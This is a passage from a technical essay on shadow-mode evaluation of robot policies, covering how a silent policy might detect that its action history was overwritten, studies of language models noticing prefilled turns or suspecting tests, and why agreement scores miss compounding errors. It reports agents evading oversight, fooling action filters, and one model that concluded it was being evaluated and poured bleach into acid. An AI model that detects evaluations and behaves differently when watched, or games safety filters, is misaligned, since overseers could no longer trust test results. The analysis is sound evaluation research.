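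All of this assumes that the policy can work out what it would have done. A network with no memory that receives only the current sensor readings and one previous action can't do that, because it no longer has the readings on which it would have based that action. It could still compare a recorded speed of 0.80 with a wheel speed of 1.0, but overwriting the recorded action removes that mismatch. Overwriting also creates a mismatch between the executed action and the one the policy would have chosen, which this network can't detect.

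A policy with memory could also test whether its commands are being executed. It might command a slight slowdown at every lamp post and then look for the slowdown in its history. In plain shadow mode, the slowdown would appear in the recorded actions but not in the motion. With overwriting, it would appear in neither. There is no sign that any robot policy does this, and a smoothness penalty in training would discourage it, but a general-purpose model could come up with the idea.

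### Leftover commands

Action surprise builds up slowly because the policy compares each action with a range of actions it might have taken. A leftover command is a single exact value, so the policy can notice a mismatch much sooner. Suppose the evaluator replaces the recorded speeds but leaves in memory the plan of ten speeds that the policy made a second ago. The last speed in that plan is 0.87 m/s, but the history contains 1.0 m/s. In deployment the two would match unless something had interrupted the plan, so one comparison is enough to notice the replacement. The evaluator can prevent this by overwriting or clearing every memory that holds the policy's own commands.

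The format of the numbers can also reveal the overwrite. If the policy chooses speeds in steps of 0.05 m/s and the history contains 1.03, the policy cannot have chosen that speed. Rounding the operator's actions to the policy's steps fixes this but introduces a small motion mismatch of at most 0.025 m/s, or about 0.03 nats per step.

Even a perfect overwrite can leave a trace of the action the policy selected. A transformer policy may select its action while processing the latest observation, before it outputs anything. The vectors it computed for that observation then contain information about that action. They are a legitimate part of its input, and recomputing them would give the same result.

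### Innocent explanations

A policy that detects a mismatch can infer only that its commands and the robot's actions differ. It would need more evidence to conclude that it has no control, and still more to conclude that somebody is evaluating it. Langlois and Everitt list several ordinary reasons a robot may not execute the action its policy chose: a human overseer interrupts, a constraint rules out the action, an actuator has a defect, or engineers compressed the policy to fit the hardware.

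Each of these explanations would result in a different pattern. With a motor delay of 0.3 seconds, the motion matches the commands from three steps earlier. A safety filter changes commands near obstacles or speed limits and passes the rest, so the policy still influences the motion most of the time. Badly calibrated wheels produce an error proportional to speed. In plain shadow mode, the policy's commands never affect the motion.

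A human override is the hardest case to distinguish from shadow mode, because while it lasts the robot behaves the same way. Suppose that in every 1,000 stretches of driving, 50 are human overrides and one is a shadow evaluation. A mismatch between the policy's chosen actions and the executed ones can make it certain that somebody else is driving, but an override remains 50 times as likely as a shadow evaluation, because both are equally likely to produce the mismatch. Only other evidence can change these odds, such as the length of the stretch, since operators usually hand control back after a while.

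The same applies to action surprise. If the robot's software also records executed actions in normal operation, including those that a filter or an overseer changed, the policy's history has often contained actions it didn't choose.

Training also affects whether a policy has any reason to detect such interference. Langlois and Everitt describe how an agent could get around it, either by steering towards situations with less interference, for example by hiding from oversight, or by choosing actions that don't trigger it. Algorithms that maximise the reward from actions as executed can favour both strategies. Those that solve the Bellman optimality equation favour neither, because they ignore the interference. Langlois and Everitt also cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned inputs that fooled the filter checking its actions. That agent was still learning while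 the filter was in place, whereas a fixed policy in shadow mode can use only what it learned earlier.

### Information, hypotheses and unfamiliar input

A network that receives a recorded speed of 0.80 and a wheel speed of 1.0 has information about whether it is in control, but it may not represent the hypothesis "I am not in control." To do so, it would need an internal state that responds to different signs of lost control, such as a speed mismatch, a braking command without effect or an unexpected turn, and that affects what it does next. Nothing in the training of most robot policies has required such a state. The humanoid robot at the mirror does test whether it generated what it sees, but only because its designers wrote that test into the algorithm. *Robot in the mirror* (2020), a review of work on self-recognition in robots, notes that most of that work was "largely engineered" in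 this way.

A network can also brake more often without any such hypothesis, because a human's jerky actions are unfamiliar input. In the log, this could look like caution under observation. An evaluator can test for this effect in a simulator by giving the policy the same jerky history while it has control. If it brakes just as often there, the unfamiliar input explains the braking.

For models that can answer questions, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, measures awareness of evaluation in two ways. Prompted awareness is how well a model can tell evaluations from real use when asked, and unprompted awareness is how often it mentions a test without being asked. A model can do well on the prompted measure and never mention a test on its own. The difference matters in shadow mode because nobody asks the policy whether it is driving.

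### Language models with replaced turns

The experiments most similar to overwriting were done on language models. Evaluators often write part of a model's side of a conversation and let the model continue, a practice called prefilling. As with overwriting, the model's record of its own output then contains something it did not produce. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can notice the insertion.

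To avoid topics on which a model would object to the inserted text anyway, the researchers used 1,527 harmless either-or questions, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbuster games. They asked each question in seven wordings and kept the ones that a model answered the same way every time, which left 652 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Then they inserted text arguing for one option, in the model's reasoning, at the start of its answer, or as a complete earlier reply followed by a request for a final answer.

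The experiment measured detection, where the model says when asked afterwards that some of the text was not its own, and resistance, where its final answer goes against the inserted text. When the inserted text argued against the model's usual preference, Opus 4.5 detected it in 9–35% of cases, depending on where it was inserted. Opus 4.5 never flagged an unaltered conversation. Four of the eight models hardly detected anything.

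Detection and resistance often came apart in Opus 4.5:

| Where the text was inserted | Detected but followed | Resisted but not detected |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| Opening of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier reply | 4% | 28% |

Detection also depended mainly on the style of the inserted text, while resistance depended mainly on whether the text argued against the model's preference. When another model rephrased the text, the odds that Opus 4.5 detected it rose almost fivefold, with little or no effect on resistance. When the text argued against the model's preference instead of for it, the odds of resistance rose 32-fold, but the odds of detection rose only 1.7-fold.

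The delivery robot's policy resists in the same sense. With 1.0 m/s in its history, it proposes 0.98, a step back towards its preferred 0.80. The rule's arithmetic produces this step without the policy detecting the overwrite. An evaluator therefore can't conclude that a silent policy has detected the overwrite just because its proposals keep pulling away from the operator's actions.

Some of the detection came from clumsy insertion. When Opus 4.5 explained why it had flagged inserted reasoning, it cited odd structure 97% of the time, almost always a visible marker that the model rarely writes for casual questions. In longer records of software tasks, the evaluation software had added hidden formatting tags to another model's messages. Opus 4.5 mentioned these tags as a clue, and removing them substantially changed how often it disowned the messages. Some models claimed successful work as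 their own more readily than failures, while Claude Opus 4.6 disowned most of its own successful work. Opus 4.5 flagged 88% of conversations in which the inserted turns described serious misconduct, but this figure has no control for false positives because Wang and colleagues had no comparable misconduct that the model had produced itself.

How much a model detects also depends on how the evaluator asks. With the most effective question, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of the reasoning insertions. In a separate test on ordinary conversations, Opus 4.6 was the best of 14 models at picking out replaced turns when asked. But models that only had to continue the conversation almost never commented on the replaced turns, and only Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did.

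The result on spontaneous comments is probably the most relevant to a robot policy. The detection rates are of little use here, because most robot policies have no way to answer a question about authorship. The finding about style should carry over better, because human driving also has stylistic features, such as reaction times, small corrections and the way a person eases off before a corner. A single speed reveals much less style than a sentence does, but a policy that acts ten times a second collects 36,000 speeds in an hour. However, a policy trained on human demonstrations may be unable to tell the operator's style from its own.

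### Entropy on a model's own text

A model may react to foreign text without reporting it. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for such a reaction in the entropy of a model's predictions,

H = −Σ p(w) log p(w),

where p(w) is the probability that the model gives to w as the next token. Low entropy means that the model is confident about what comes next. Five models answered the same 20 prompts, and each then processed the answers of all five. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. Since this held for each of the five in turn, it can't be explained by one model writing unusually predictable text.

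The effect grew with model size, from essentially absent at around 2 billion parameters to 0.1–0.4 nats at around 70 billion. It was also absent in a 70-billion-parameter model that had been trained only to predict general text, before any assistant training. In one model family with published checkpoints, it appeared after supervised training on example answers, so a model can develop it without training on its own output.

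Asvin G. and Lindsey traced part of the effect to something very close to action surprise. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model from Meta, keeps an internal representation of how improbable the latest token was under its own previous predictions. When the researchers pushed this representation towards higher surprise, the model's next predictions became less certain. The relationship was roughly linear:

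ΔH/H ≈ a · (S − H)/H + β.

Here H is the entropy before the token, ΔH is the change after it, S is the token's surprise, and a and β are constants fitted to the data. The average surprise of a model's own samples equals H, so S − H measures how far a token departs from what the model would normally produce. In a chat format β was strongly negative, so entropy fell even after tokens of ordinary surprise.

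If a robot policy reacted the same way, overwriting could change its commands even if the policy couldn't tell it was in shadow mode. For a normal distribution, an extra 0.1–0.4 nats of entropy widens the spread by 11–49%. The delivery robot's commands would scatter by 0.11–0.15 m/s instead of 0.10, and the policy would look more erratic in the log than it would be in deployment. These figures only convert units and are not a prediction. The reaction is most plausible in large transformers that output actions as tokens, since they work the same way as the models in the experiment. A policy that outputs one speed with no probabilities has no entropy to change. If the effect of size holds for robots, many onboard networks are too small to show the reaction, though a small network that only predicts speeds may not need 2 billion parameters to learn what its own speeds look like.

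Llama could also report that someone else had started its answer, through a different mechanism. For example, the researchers asked it to think of a food and inserted an opening about haggis. In five topics where short insertions worked, the model gave a probability of 0.56 to 0.99 that its answer had been started for it. The researchers then replaced the stored vectors for the user's question with those from a direct request for haggis. The probability fell below 0.01 in four topics and to 0.16 in the fifth. The swap lowered the probability even when they made it just before the model gave its verdict, which suggests that the model compares its answer with a stored intention only when it has to report. The part of the swap that overlapped with the surprise representation had no effect on the verdict.

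A policy's ability to say whether the recorded actions are its own can't be inferred from their effect on its behaviour, or vice versa. Even a perfect overwrite would leave the stored intention in place, because it is stored with the question, or for a robot with the observation, rather than with the replaced output. These experiments used simple prompts and models well behind the frontier, and the paper leaves open how recognition works when a model's own text alternates with a lot of outside material. A robot policy is always in that situation because it receives new sensor data between actions.

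### Suspicion of tests in robot control

Nobody altered the records of the robot-controlling models in *SayDo*, so the benchmark measures whether they suspect a test, not whether they detect an overwrite. In hazardous episodes with visible reasoning, the models voiced this suspicion 19% of the time when they gave a single answer or plan and 6% of the time when they acted step by step with feedback. Most of these cases came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which voiced suspicion in 61% of episodes when asked about an imagined robot and in 29% when it controlled the simulated arm. Claude Fable 5.2 never voiced suspicion in 603 episodes, but its reasoning was only available as summaries, and the two GPT models rarely showed any reasoning.

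For all three open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download), episodes with suspicion were less often unsafe. This looks like evidence that models behave better when they suspect a test, but the comparison pools very different settings. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was suspicious most often in chat, where it was almost always safe, and less often in the simulator, where it acted unsafely in 80% of episodes. The benchmark's published counts make it possible to calculate the gap that would appear if suspicion had no effect within any setting:

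| Model | Unsafe with suspicion / without | Expected from the mix of settings alone |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 24% / 39% | 28% / 37% |
| Kimi K3 | 25% / 38% | 29% / 37% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% / 63% | 56% / 63% |

The mix of settings accounts for well over half of the gap in the first two models and for all of it in Qwen3.8-27B. Differences between tasks could explain some of the rest. Suspicion doesn't always make a model more cautious. In one episode, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation, concluded that "the eval probably wants the pour done", and poured bleach into acid.

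A language model that controls a robot can therefore suspect, and say, that it is being tested, which a small steering network can't do. But its suspicion came from the task and the scene, and overwriting the action history changes neither. In early versions of *SayDo*, models that met a hazard immediately often suspected a test, so the final version starts with one or two harmless tasks. Shadow mode has an advantage here, regardless of the action history, because the pavement, the pedestrians and the dog are real and nobody arranged them for the policy.

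## Why errors cannot build up in a shadow log

Even if overwriting hides shadow mode perfectly, every situation in the log comes from the operator's driving. When the policy proposes a bad action, the next sensor reading and the next entry in its history are the same as if it had proposed a good one. In deployment, a bad action changes both, so errors can compound. As *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) explains, small errors carry a robot into states unlikely in the expert's demonstrations, where the policy makes further errors.

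### Two different averages

Developers often condense a shadow log into an agreement score, which measures how close the policy's commands are to the executed actions. Let π be the silent policy, β the real controller and h_t the history at step t, meaning all observations so far and all earlier recorded actions. With overwriting, the average disagreement in runs of T steps is an estimate of

L(π) = (1/T) · Σ_t E_{h_t∼β}[ ℓ(π(h_t), a_t) ].

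Here a_t is the executed action, π(h_t) is the policy's command, and ℓ is the size of the difference between them. E_{h_t∼β} is the average over histories that arise when β drives. Deployment depends on something else:

J(π)/T = (1/T) · Σ_t E_{h_t∼π}[ C(h_t, π(h_t)) ].

C is the cost, such as a delay or a collision, of taking an action in a given situation, and J(π) is the total cost of a run. The average is now over histories that the policy itself produces.

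L(π) and J(π) differ partly because ℓ differs from C, since some disagreements are harmless and a policy may even drive better than the operator. But even if C measured only disagreement with what the operator would have done, the two averages would still differ because they are taken over different histories. A thousand more hours of shadow driving would give a more precise estimate of L(π), but not an estimate of J(π).

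### Growth through the action history

The delivery robot's speed rule shows how far apart the two can be. In the overwritten log, its error is a constant 0.02 m/s.

To see what happens without overwriting, let w be the weight that the rule gives to the last recorded speed and e the error in the overwritten log. If the policy's own commands go into the history, the recorded speed is already too low by the previous error, E_{t−1}, and the rule passes on a share w of that. The new error is therefore

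E_t = e + w · E_{t−1}.

Starting from E_0 = 0, this adds up to

E_t = e · (1 + w + w² + … + w^{t−1}) = e · (1 − w^t)/(1 − w),

which approaches e/(1 − w) as long as w is between −1 and 1. For the delivery robot, w is 0.9, so the error approaches 0.02/0.1 = 0.20 m/s, ten times the logged error. The error reaches 0.13 m/s after one second and 0.18 after a little over two.

The gap between the logged error and the error the policy would build up while driving is larger for a smoother policy. If the rule still preferred 0.80 m/s but moved only a hundredth of the way there at each step, w would be 0.99. The log would then show an error of 0.002 m/s, a tenth of the earlier figure, but the robot would still end up at 0.80 m/s if the policy were driving. Smoothness alone improves the agreement score here, as copying past actions would.

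### Growth through the world

The speed error also adds up to a distance. After 60 seconds under the policy's control, the robot is about 12 metres behind where the operator would have driven it. If the operator would have reached a pedestrian crossing just before the light changed, the robot would arrive after the change, among people who were not there before. The shadow log has no readings from that situation, so it has no policy command to evaluate.

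Steering errors grow faster. Suppose the policy always steers too far left by a curvature of 0.01 per metre. If nothing corrects it, the robot drifts sideways by ½ × 0.01 × s² metres after travelling s metres. That is half a metre after 10 metres and two metres after 20, which is enough to take it off most pavements. In shadow mode the operator keeps the robot on its path, so the logged disagreement stays at 0.01 per metre throughout.

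A policy that sees the kerb approaching might steer back. Whether it does depends on how it responds to camera images from the edge of the pavement, and a careful operator rarely produces such images. *Beyond Behavior Cloning in Autonomous Driving* (Karkus, Igl and colleagues, 2025) describes the same gap in training. Developers commonly train driving policies on separate recorded moments, but in use the policy's actions influence what it observes next.

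### Teacher forcing

Language models usually learn by teacher forcing, which closely resembles overwriting. The model predicts the next token of a text, and training then adds the correct token to its input, however wrong the prediction was. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) calls this a "comfort zone", because the model never has to continue from its own mistakes, as it does when it generates text by itself.

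Researchers can measure the difference directly, since a text model can run both ways on the same prompts. *DistillLens* (2026) trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher" and uses a metric called excess accumulated error:

(R(l) − l · ε(l)) / (l · ε(l)) × 100%.

R(l) is the student's total divergence from the teacher when it writes l tokens by itself, and ε(l) is its average divergence per token when the teacher has written everything before that token. The percentage by which R(l) exceeds l × ε(l) would be zero if the student's own mistakes had no effect on its later predictions. For the delivery robot's speed, the errors at the 600 steps of the first minute add up to about 118 m/s with the policy's own history and 12 m/s with the operator's, so a similar calculation gives 885%.

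*Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) made the same kind of comparison on 1,000 held-out examples with responses longer than 100 tokens. The gap between the two accumulated errors widened as the responses got longer.

The effect is more serious in some domains than in others. *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens* (2025) cites evidence that it may matter little for text, but finds a considerable loss of quality when a model generates audio tokens from its own past output. The loss was larger for models that predict several tokens at once, since one wrong token is enough to spoil the step. A further stage that refined the output removed much of the loss.

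Shadow mode only partly resembles teacher forcing. When a text model generates on its own, its outputs affect its later inputs only through its action history, whereas a robot's actions also affect them by moving the robot. Resetting the robot's action history to the operator's actions is equivalent to teacher forcing, but in shadow mode the operator's driving also keeps the robot's position "correct" at every step.

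### One disagreement in the log, 37 failed steps in control

In the standard example of compounding error, a policy makes a mistake with probability ε = 0.01 at each step, and after one mistake every later step fails too. For instance, the delivery robot might roll off the kerb and be unable to get back up.

Over 100 steps, a shadow log contains one disagreement on average, because the operator's control undoes the effect of each mistake. If the policy is in control, step t succeeds only if there has been no mistake up to and including that step, which has probability 0.99^t. The expected number of failed steps is

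Σ_{t=1}^{100} (1 − 0.99^t) ≈ 37.

Over 200 steps, the log shows two disagreements, but the policy fails 114 steps when it acts on its own. To average no more than one failed step in a 100-step run, the policy could make only about one mistake in 5,000 steps.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a general limit on this growth. If a policy makes mistakes with probability ε in the situations that the expert encounters, and no step costs more than 1, then

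J(π) ≤ J(β) + T² · ε,

with β as the expert. The square comes from multiplying two things that both grow with the length of the run: the number of chances to make a mistake, and the number of steps that a mistake can spoil. The limit is 100 extra failed steps in the example above, so the actual 37 is well within it. Some problems do have costs that grow with T², so the theorem can't promise linear growth without further assumptions.

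Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an earlier example by Kääriäinen, in which the learner trains with the previous correct output as its input. The expected number of mistakes when it runs by itself is

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^{T+1})/(4ε) + 1/2.

This formula applies to a string of 0s and 1s in which each symbol should repeat the one before. A copying error makes every later symbol wrong until another error flips them back. For ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the formula gives about 29 wrong symbols, compared with one under teacher forcing. Most of the gap remains even when a second error can cancel the first.

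Growth can be much slower if mistakes are easy to repair. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell also proved that

J(π) ≤ J(β) + u · T · ε,

where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always get the robot back on track within five steps, u is about 5 and the policy adds at most about five failed steps in 100. But ε in this formula is the mistake rate in the situations the policy itself reaches, and a shadow log provides the rate in the operator's situations. A policy that errs in 1% of ordinary situations and 50% of unusual ones would log the 1%.

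Their training method, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects the missing data. The learned policy drives, an expert labels each situation it reaches with the right action, and the next policy trains on everything collected so far. This is almost shadow mode with the roles exchanged, since the policy determines where the robot goes and the log records the expert's actions. The expert typically drives in the first round, so the first dataset covers the same kind of situations as a shadow log. Later rounds add situations that a shadow log lacks. DAgger remains a standard method for reducing compounding errors, according to *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*.

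### When longer runs need no more demonstrations

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, challenged the idea that imitation from recorded demonstrations inevitably gets harder as runs get longer. They studied policies trained with log loss, which penalises a policy by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the expert's action. For an expert that always takes the same action in the same situation, they proved that

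(expert's reward) − (policy's reward) ≤ 4R · D²(P_π, P_β).

R is the range of the total reward over a run, and D² is the squared Hellinger distance, a measure of how differently the two controllers distribute probability over whole runs. D² shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. The bound doesn't depend on the length T if R stays fixed and the difficulty of learning the policy doesn't grow with T.

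That requires several assumptions. The expert's policy has to be among those the learner can choose from, and the learner has to use the same parameters at every step, as a neural network usually does. If the total reward grows with T, the bound grows in proportion to T, and if every step also has its own parameters, the growth is quadratic again. Learning is generally slower when the expert's actions vary at random, as a human's do. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the learned policies did no worse on longer runs once Foster and colleagues had put rewards on a common scale.

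This is consistent with the 37 failed steps. Foster and colleagues put an upper bound on how many demonstrations a learner needs to do well, whereas the example starts from a policy that errs at 1% of steps. With enough demonstrations, training with log loss can lower that rate further for longer runs, but a finished policy with a 1% error rate still fails just as often.

Their proof suggests a better way to read a shadow log, which is to use the probability ρ that the policy and the expert disagree at least once in a run, rather than the average number of disagreements per step. The policy's loss of reward is at most R · ρ, and ρ is the same whichever of the two is driving. This is easiest to see with an overwritten history. Until the first disagreement, the operator's actions are exactly the ones the policy would have taken, so the log up to that point is a valid sample of the policy's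 own driving. In the example, 63% of runs contain a disagreement and a run can have at most 100 failed steps, so the policy fails on at most 63 steps per run on average. This limit is valid but loose, since the true average is 37.

For the delivery robot it is useless, since 0.98 and 1.0 m/s already disagree at the first step of every run.

### Small errors in continuous actions

The delivery robot's problem is typical of robots because speeds and steering angles are continuous. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a learner can reduce its average error towards zero and still almost never match the expert exactly. The guarantees above based on counting exact mismatches then give no useful bound, and performance depends on whether small errors shrink or grow.

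The recursion from the action history gives a rough idea of the range. Let g be the share of an existing error that is still there one step later, whether it persists through the history or the world, and suppose the policy adds the same small error e at every step. After 100 steps, the total is:

| Share of the error carried over, g | Error after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2e |
| 0.9 | 10e |
| 1.0 | 100e |
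| 1.05 | about 2,600e |

The log shows e in every row.

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that errors can grow exponentially even in systems that look safe. In their main theorem, the effect of any disturbance to the robot dies away exponentially if nobody intervenes, and the system is also stable when the expert is in control. Even so, in some tasks a learner can have a small error on the expert's data but an error larger by a factor proportional to 1.05^T, up to a ceiling, when it controls the robot for T steps. For 100 steps, 1.05^T is about 130.

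The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert. Each expert's policy is stable on its own system but would be unstable on the other, and the demonstrations don't contain enough information to determine which system the learner is in. Applying no control would be safe on both systems but would imitate either expert poorly. In a simulation of such a system, policies that applied no control or random control made larger errors at first but eventually did better than all the learned policies.

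This theorem applies to any learner that uses only the demonstrations, as long as the resulting policy is smooth, depends only on the current state, and adds either no random noise or the same random noise in every state. A policy with an action history depends on more than the current state, so the theorem doesn't cover it, and its errors may or may not grow this way. For dynamics that may be unstable, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that no method of learning from demonstrations alone can rule out exponential error growth.

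Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, find a worst case of 2^T · ε for policies that use only the latest observation. For policies that act on an observation from k steps earlier, or plan chunks of k actions, they prove a limit proportional to (k + 1)^{T/k} · ε. With T = 100 and k = 50, that reduces the factor from about 10^30 to 2,601. These are worst cases, and a real robot is unlikely to come near the first number. If each action is a position that the robot moves to, the growth falls to about T².

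The older observation helps because the policy had less time to accumulate errors before it was recorded. A shadow log would show none of this advantage, since the silent policy's errors don't affect the observations. Lazzati and colleagues also found simulated tasks in which policies with about the same error on human data differed considerably in success.

### When feedback corrects errors

Some policies make errors that their own later actions repair. A shadow log may be unable to distinguish them from policies whose later actions make things worse, and a small extension of the delivery robot shows why. Suppose the robot has a timetable and the policy receives d, its distance behind schedule in metres. The speed rule becomes

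c_t = 0.9 · a_{t−1} + 0.08 + k · d_{t−1}.

A sensible policy speeds up when it is late, so k is positive. But a network could learn a negative k if, for example, the people in its training data fell behind mostly on crowded pavements, where they had to drive slowly. The operator in the shadow run is always on time, so d is 0 in every reading and k has no effect on any logged command.

| Response to being late | Error in the overwritten log | With the policy in control |
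|---|---|---|
| None (k = 0) | 0.02 m/s | About 12 m behind after a minute, and falling further behind |
| Speeds up (k = 0.02) | 0.02 m/s | Settles at 1.0 m/s, 1 m behind |
| Slows down (k = −0.02) | 0.02 m/s | Stands still after about 11 seconds |

The second policy corrects its error because it drives faster when it falls behind, until the extra speed cancels the shortfall of 0.02. The third turns the same small error into a complete stop, but all three policies produce identical logs.

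An operator who was sometimes late would expose the difference. At one metre behind schedule and a recorded speed of 1.0 m/s, the second policy commands 1.00 m/s and the third 0.96. In a related result for training, Simchowitz and colleagues found that ordinary imitation avoids severe compounding of errors if the expert keeps the system stable and the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path. Very consistent operators are a disadvantage because their logs don't include the policy's reactions to small deviations.

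If the policy and the robot are stable together, Simchowitz and colleagues can also limit the damage. Suppose a disturbance shrinks to at most B · ρ^t of its original size after t steps, with ρ below 1, and the policy's command changes by at most λ for each unit of change in its input. Then, for costs that change no faster than the states and actions themselves, the error in control is at most

B/(1 − ρ) · (2 + λ)

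times the error on the expert's data. For the original speed rule, with the last recorded speed as the state, B = 1 and both ρ and λ are 0.9. The limit is 29 times the logged error, and the actual factor is 10.

An evaluator can't assume this stability just because the robot is stable when the operator drives. Simchowitz and colleagues give examples in which a policy is stable on one system and unstable on another, although both systems are stable by themselves. ρ has to describe the silent policy's loop, which shadow mode never closes.

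In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) measured how errors develop in twelve simulated robot-arm tasks. He added an error about the size of the policy's usual prediction error to a single action, then compared the motion that followed with an undisturbed run. After the error, the robot either replayed a fixed series of actions or followed the policy as it replanned at every step. Goyal counted an error as clearly growing if it at least doubled over 24 steps, and as clearly shrinking if it at least halved.

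Replanning often stopped an error from clearly growing but rarely made it shrink. With replanning, the error clearly shrank in only 3 to 88 of the states tested per task, compared with hundreds where it didn't. Errors seemed to grow in a much larger share of states over 8 steps than over 24, because most of the growth happened in the first few steps.

An error that neither doubles nor halves in 24 steps grows or shrinks by at most about 3% per step. If a policy repeated the same error at every step, the total could build up to about 35 times the size of a single error, even if each one shrank by 3% per step. Goyal added only one error at a time, so his measurements don't show whether repeated errors add up like this, and he didn't test whether they cause a task to fail. But his measurements are a reason not to assume that a policy trained on demonstrations will correct its own mistakes.

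Many robots pass each command to a low-level controller that pulls the joint towards the commanded position. Seo (2026), in *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, shows that the risk of failure depends on the policy's prediction error multiplied by how much this controller amplifies it. Stiff, weakly damped settings have the loosest guarantees, so developers who look only at prediction error can choose the wrong settings. In shadow mode, the silent policy's commands never reach the low-level controller.

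Many recent policies choose from a fixed set of action tokens, which adds a small rounding error to nearly every command. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) concludes that these errors can accumulate without limit unless the system is stable enough. In an overwritten log, they never exceed the rounding error of a single step.

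## How the real controller's past actions raise the agreement score

Overwriting keeps the policy's errors from building up and also gives the policy a strong hint about the next executed action. Robots' actions change slowly, so the operator's last action is usually close to the next one. A policy that repeats the last recorded action can get a high agreement score without using its cameras.

### What pure copying scores

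Suppose the executed actions are scaled to have a variance of 1, and neighbouring actions have a correlation of ρ. A policy that always outputs a_{t−1} has a mean squared error of

E[(a_t − a_{t−1})²] = Var(a_t) + Var(a_{t−1}) − 2 · Cov(a_t, a_{t−1}) = 2(1 − ρ).

For ρ = 0.98, copying the last action gives an error of 0.04. Always guessing the average action would give an error of 1, so copying reduces the error by 96%. The best linear prediction from the last action alone, ρ · a_{t−1}, has an error of 1 − ρ² = 0.0396, which is hardly better.

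The score also depends on how often the robot acts, so it can improve without any change to the policy. If the delivery robot moved in the same way but acted twenty times a second instead of ten, the correlation between neighbouring actions would rise to about 0.99 (assuming it decays exponentially with time), and the error from copying would halve.

### A policy that appears to brake

A cyclist crosses the pavement, and the operator slows the delivery robot from 1.0 m/s to 0 in ten equal steps. The silent policy uses the same speed rule as before, c_t = 0.9 · a_{t−1} + 0.08. It has no camera input, so it cannot react to the cyclist.

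| Step | Operator's speed (m/s) | Policy's command, operator's actions in the history | Policy's command, its own actions in the history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.87 |

When executed actions overwrite the policy's own commands in its history, the policy seems to brake slightly late. Its error rises from 0.08 to 0.17 m/s and averages 0.125. With its own commands in the history, it never brakes, and it still commands 0.87 m/s when the operator has stopped.

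While the robot stands still, the overwritten log shows a command of 0.08 m/s at every step, which looks like a small calibration fault. If the policy were in control, the robot would start moving again, with commands rising from 0.08 to 0.15 and then 0.22 m/s.

The pull towards the operator's actions also makes overwriting hard for the policy to detect. Action surprise grows with the square of the gap between the policy's prediction and the operator's action, and the agreement score uses the same squared error. A history that halves the average squared error also halves the evidence that somebody else chose the actions, so better concealment comes with a more inflated score. A policy can also score well by choosing the same actions as the operator for the same reasons, and the score alone doesn't distinguish this from inflation.

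### Causal confusion and copycat policies

Researchers found this problem in policies trained on recorded demonstrations. Testing such a policy on held-out demonstrations is much like scoring an overwritten shadow log, because the demonstrator produced everything in the policy's history.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network trained on images that include the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on. It predicts the driver's actions well but fails on the road, because the light is an effect of braking. A network trained with the dashboard masked out drives better, even though it has less information.

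"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" compares two policies on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. Both policies had the same architecture and were trained on the same demonstrations, but one also received the previous action, which appeared in the games as a symbol on the screen. Both learned to predict held-out demonstrations almost perfectly. The policy with the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the other, or failed completely. In Pong, it predicted the held-out actions better than the other policy but played worse.

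De Haan and colleagues also reproduce another group's results from a driving simulation in the video game GTA V. Giving the policy the car's past positions improved its predictions on held-out data, but the policy then covered 46% less distance and had almost twice as many collisions.

In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) named the most common form of this the copycat problem. Their example is a driver who waits at a red light and sets off when it turns green. A policy that copies the driver's previous action is wrong at just one step of the recording, but if it controlled the car, it would wait at the light forever.

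The policies in their experiments received a simulated robot's joint positions at two successive moments rather than the past actions themselves, but a network can often infer the last action from these positions. To measure copying, the researchers trained a small network to predict each next action from the previous nine. Across six tasks, its error was 3 to almost 40 times lower on the learned policies' runs than on the expert's. Under some policies, a running robot never started to move.

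Wen and colleagues trained policies to discard information about the previous action unless that information was also in the next action. On a one-legged hopping robot, this increased the average reward from 293 to 683 but raised the error on held-out demonstrations more than tenfold, so an agreement score would have ranked the worse policy higher.

*Aero-VPA* (Lee, 2026) describes a policy for a simulated drone that receives the drone's last velocity command as an input. On held-out expert flights, the policy's median error was 0.02 m/s. When it flew the drone itself, it completed none of 60 missions through a forest. Swapping the last command for one from another moment changed the policy's output by a median of 0.85 m/s, while swapping the camera image or the goal changed it by 0.01 m/s.

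Removing that input didn't help, because the policy copied the measured velocity instead. The copying also continued when training gave more weight to moments of change, or hid the velocity and the last command half the time. The preprint comes from the company that built the system, and each training method was run only once.

Lee later added a safety filter that alters the drone's commands, and the filtered command is fed back into the policy's input. This is an example of overwriting in a learned robot policy, although the policy still influenced the flight.

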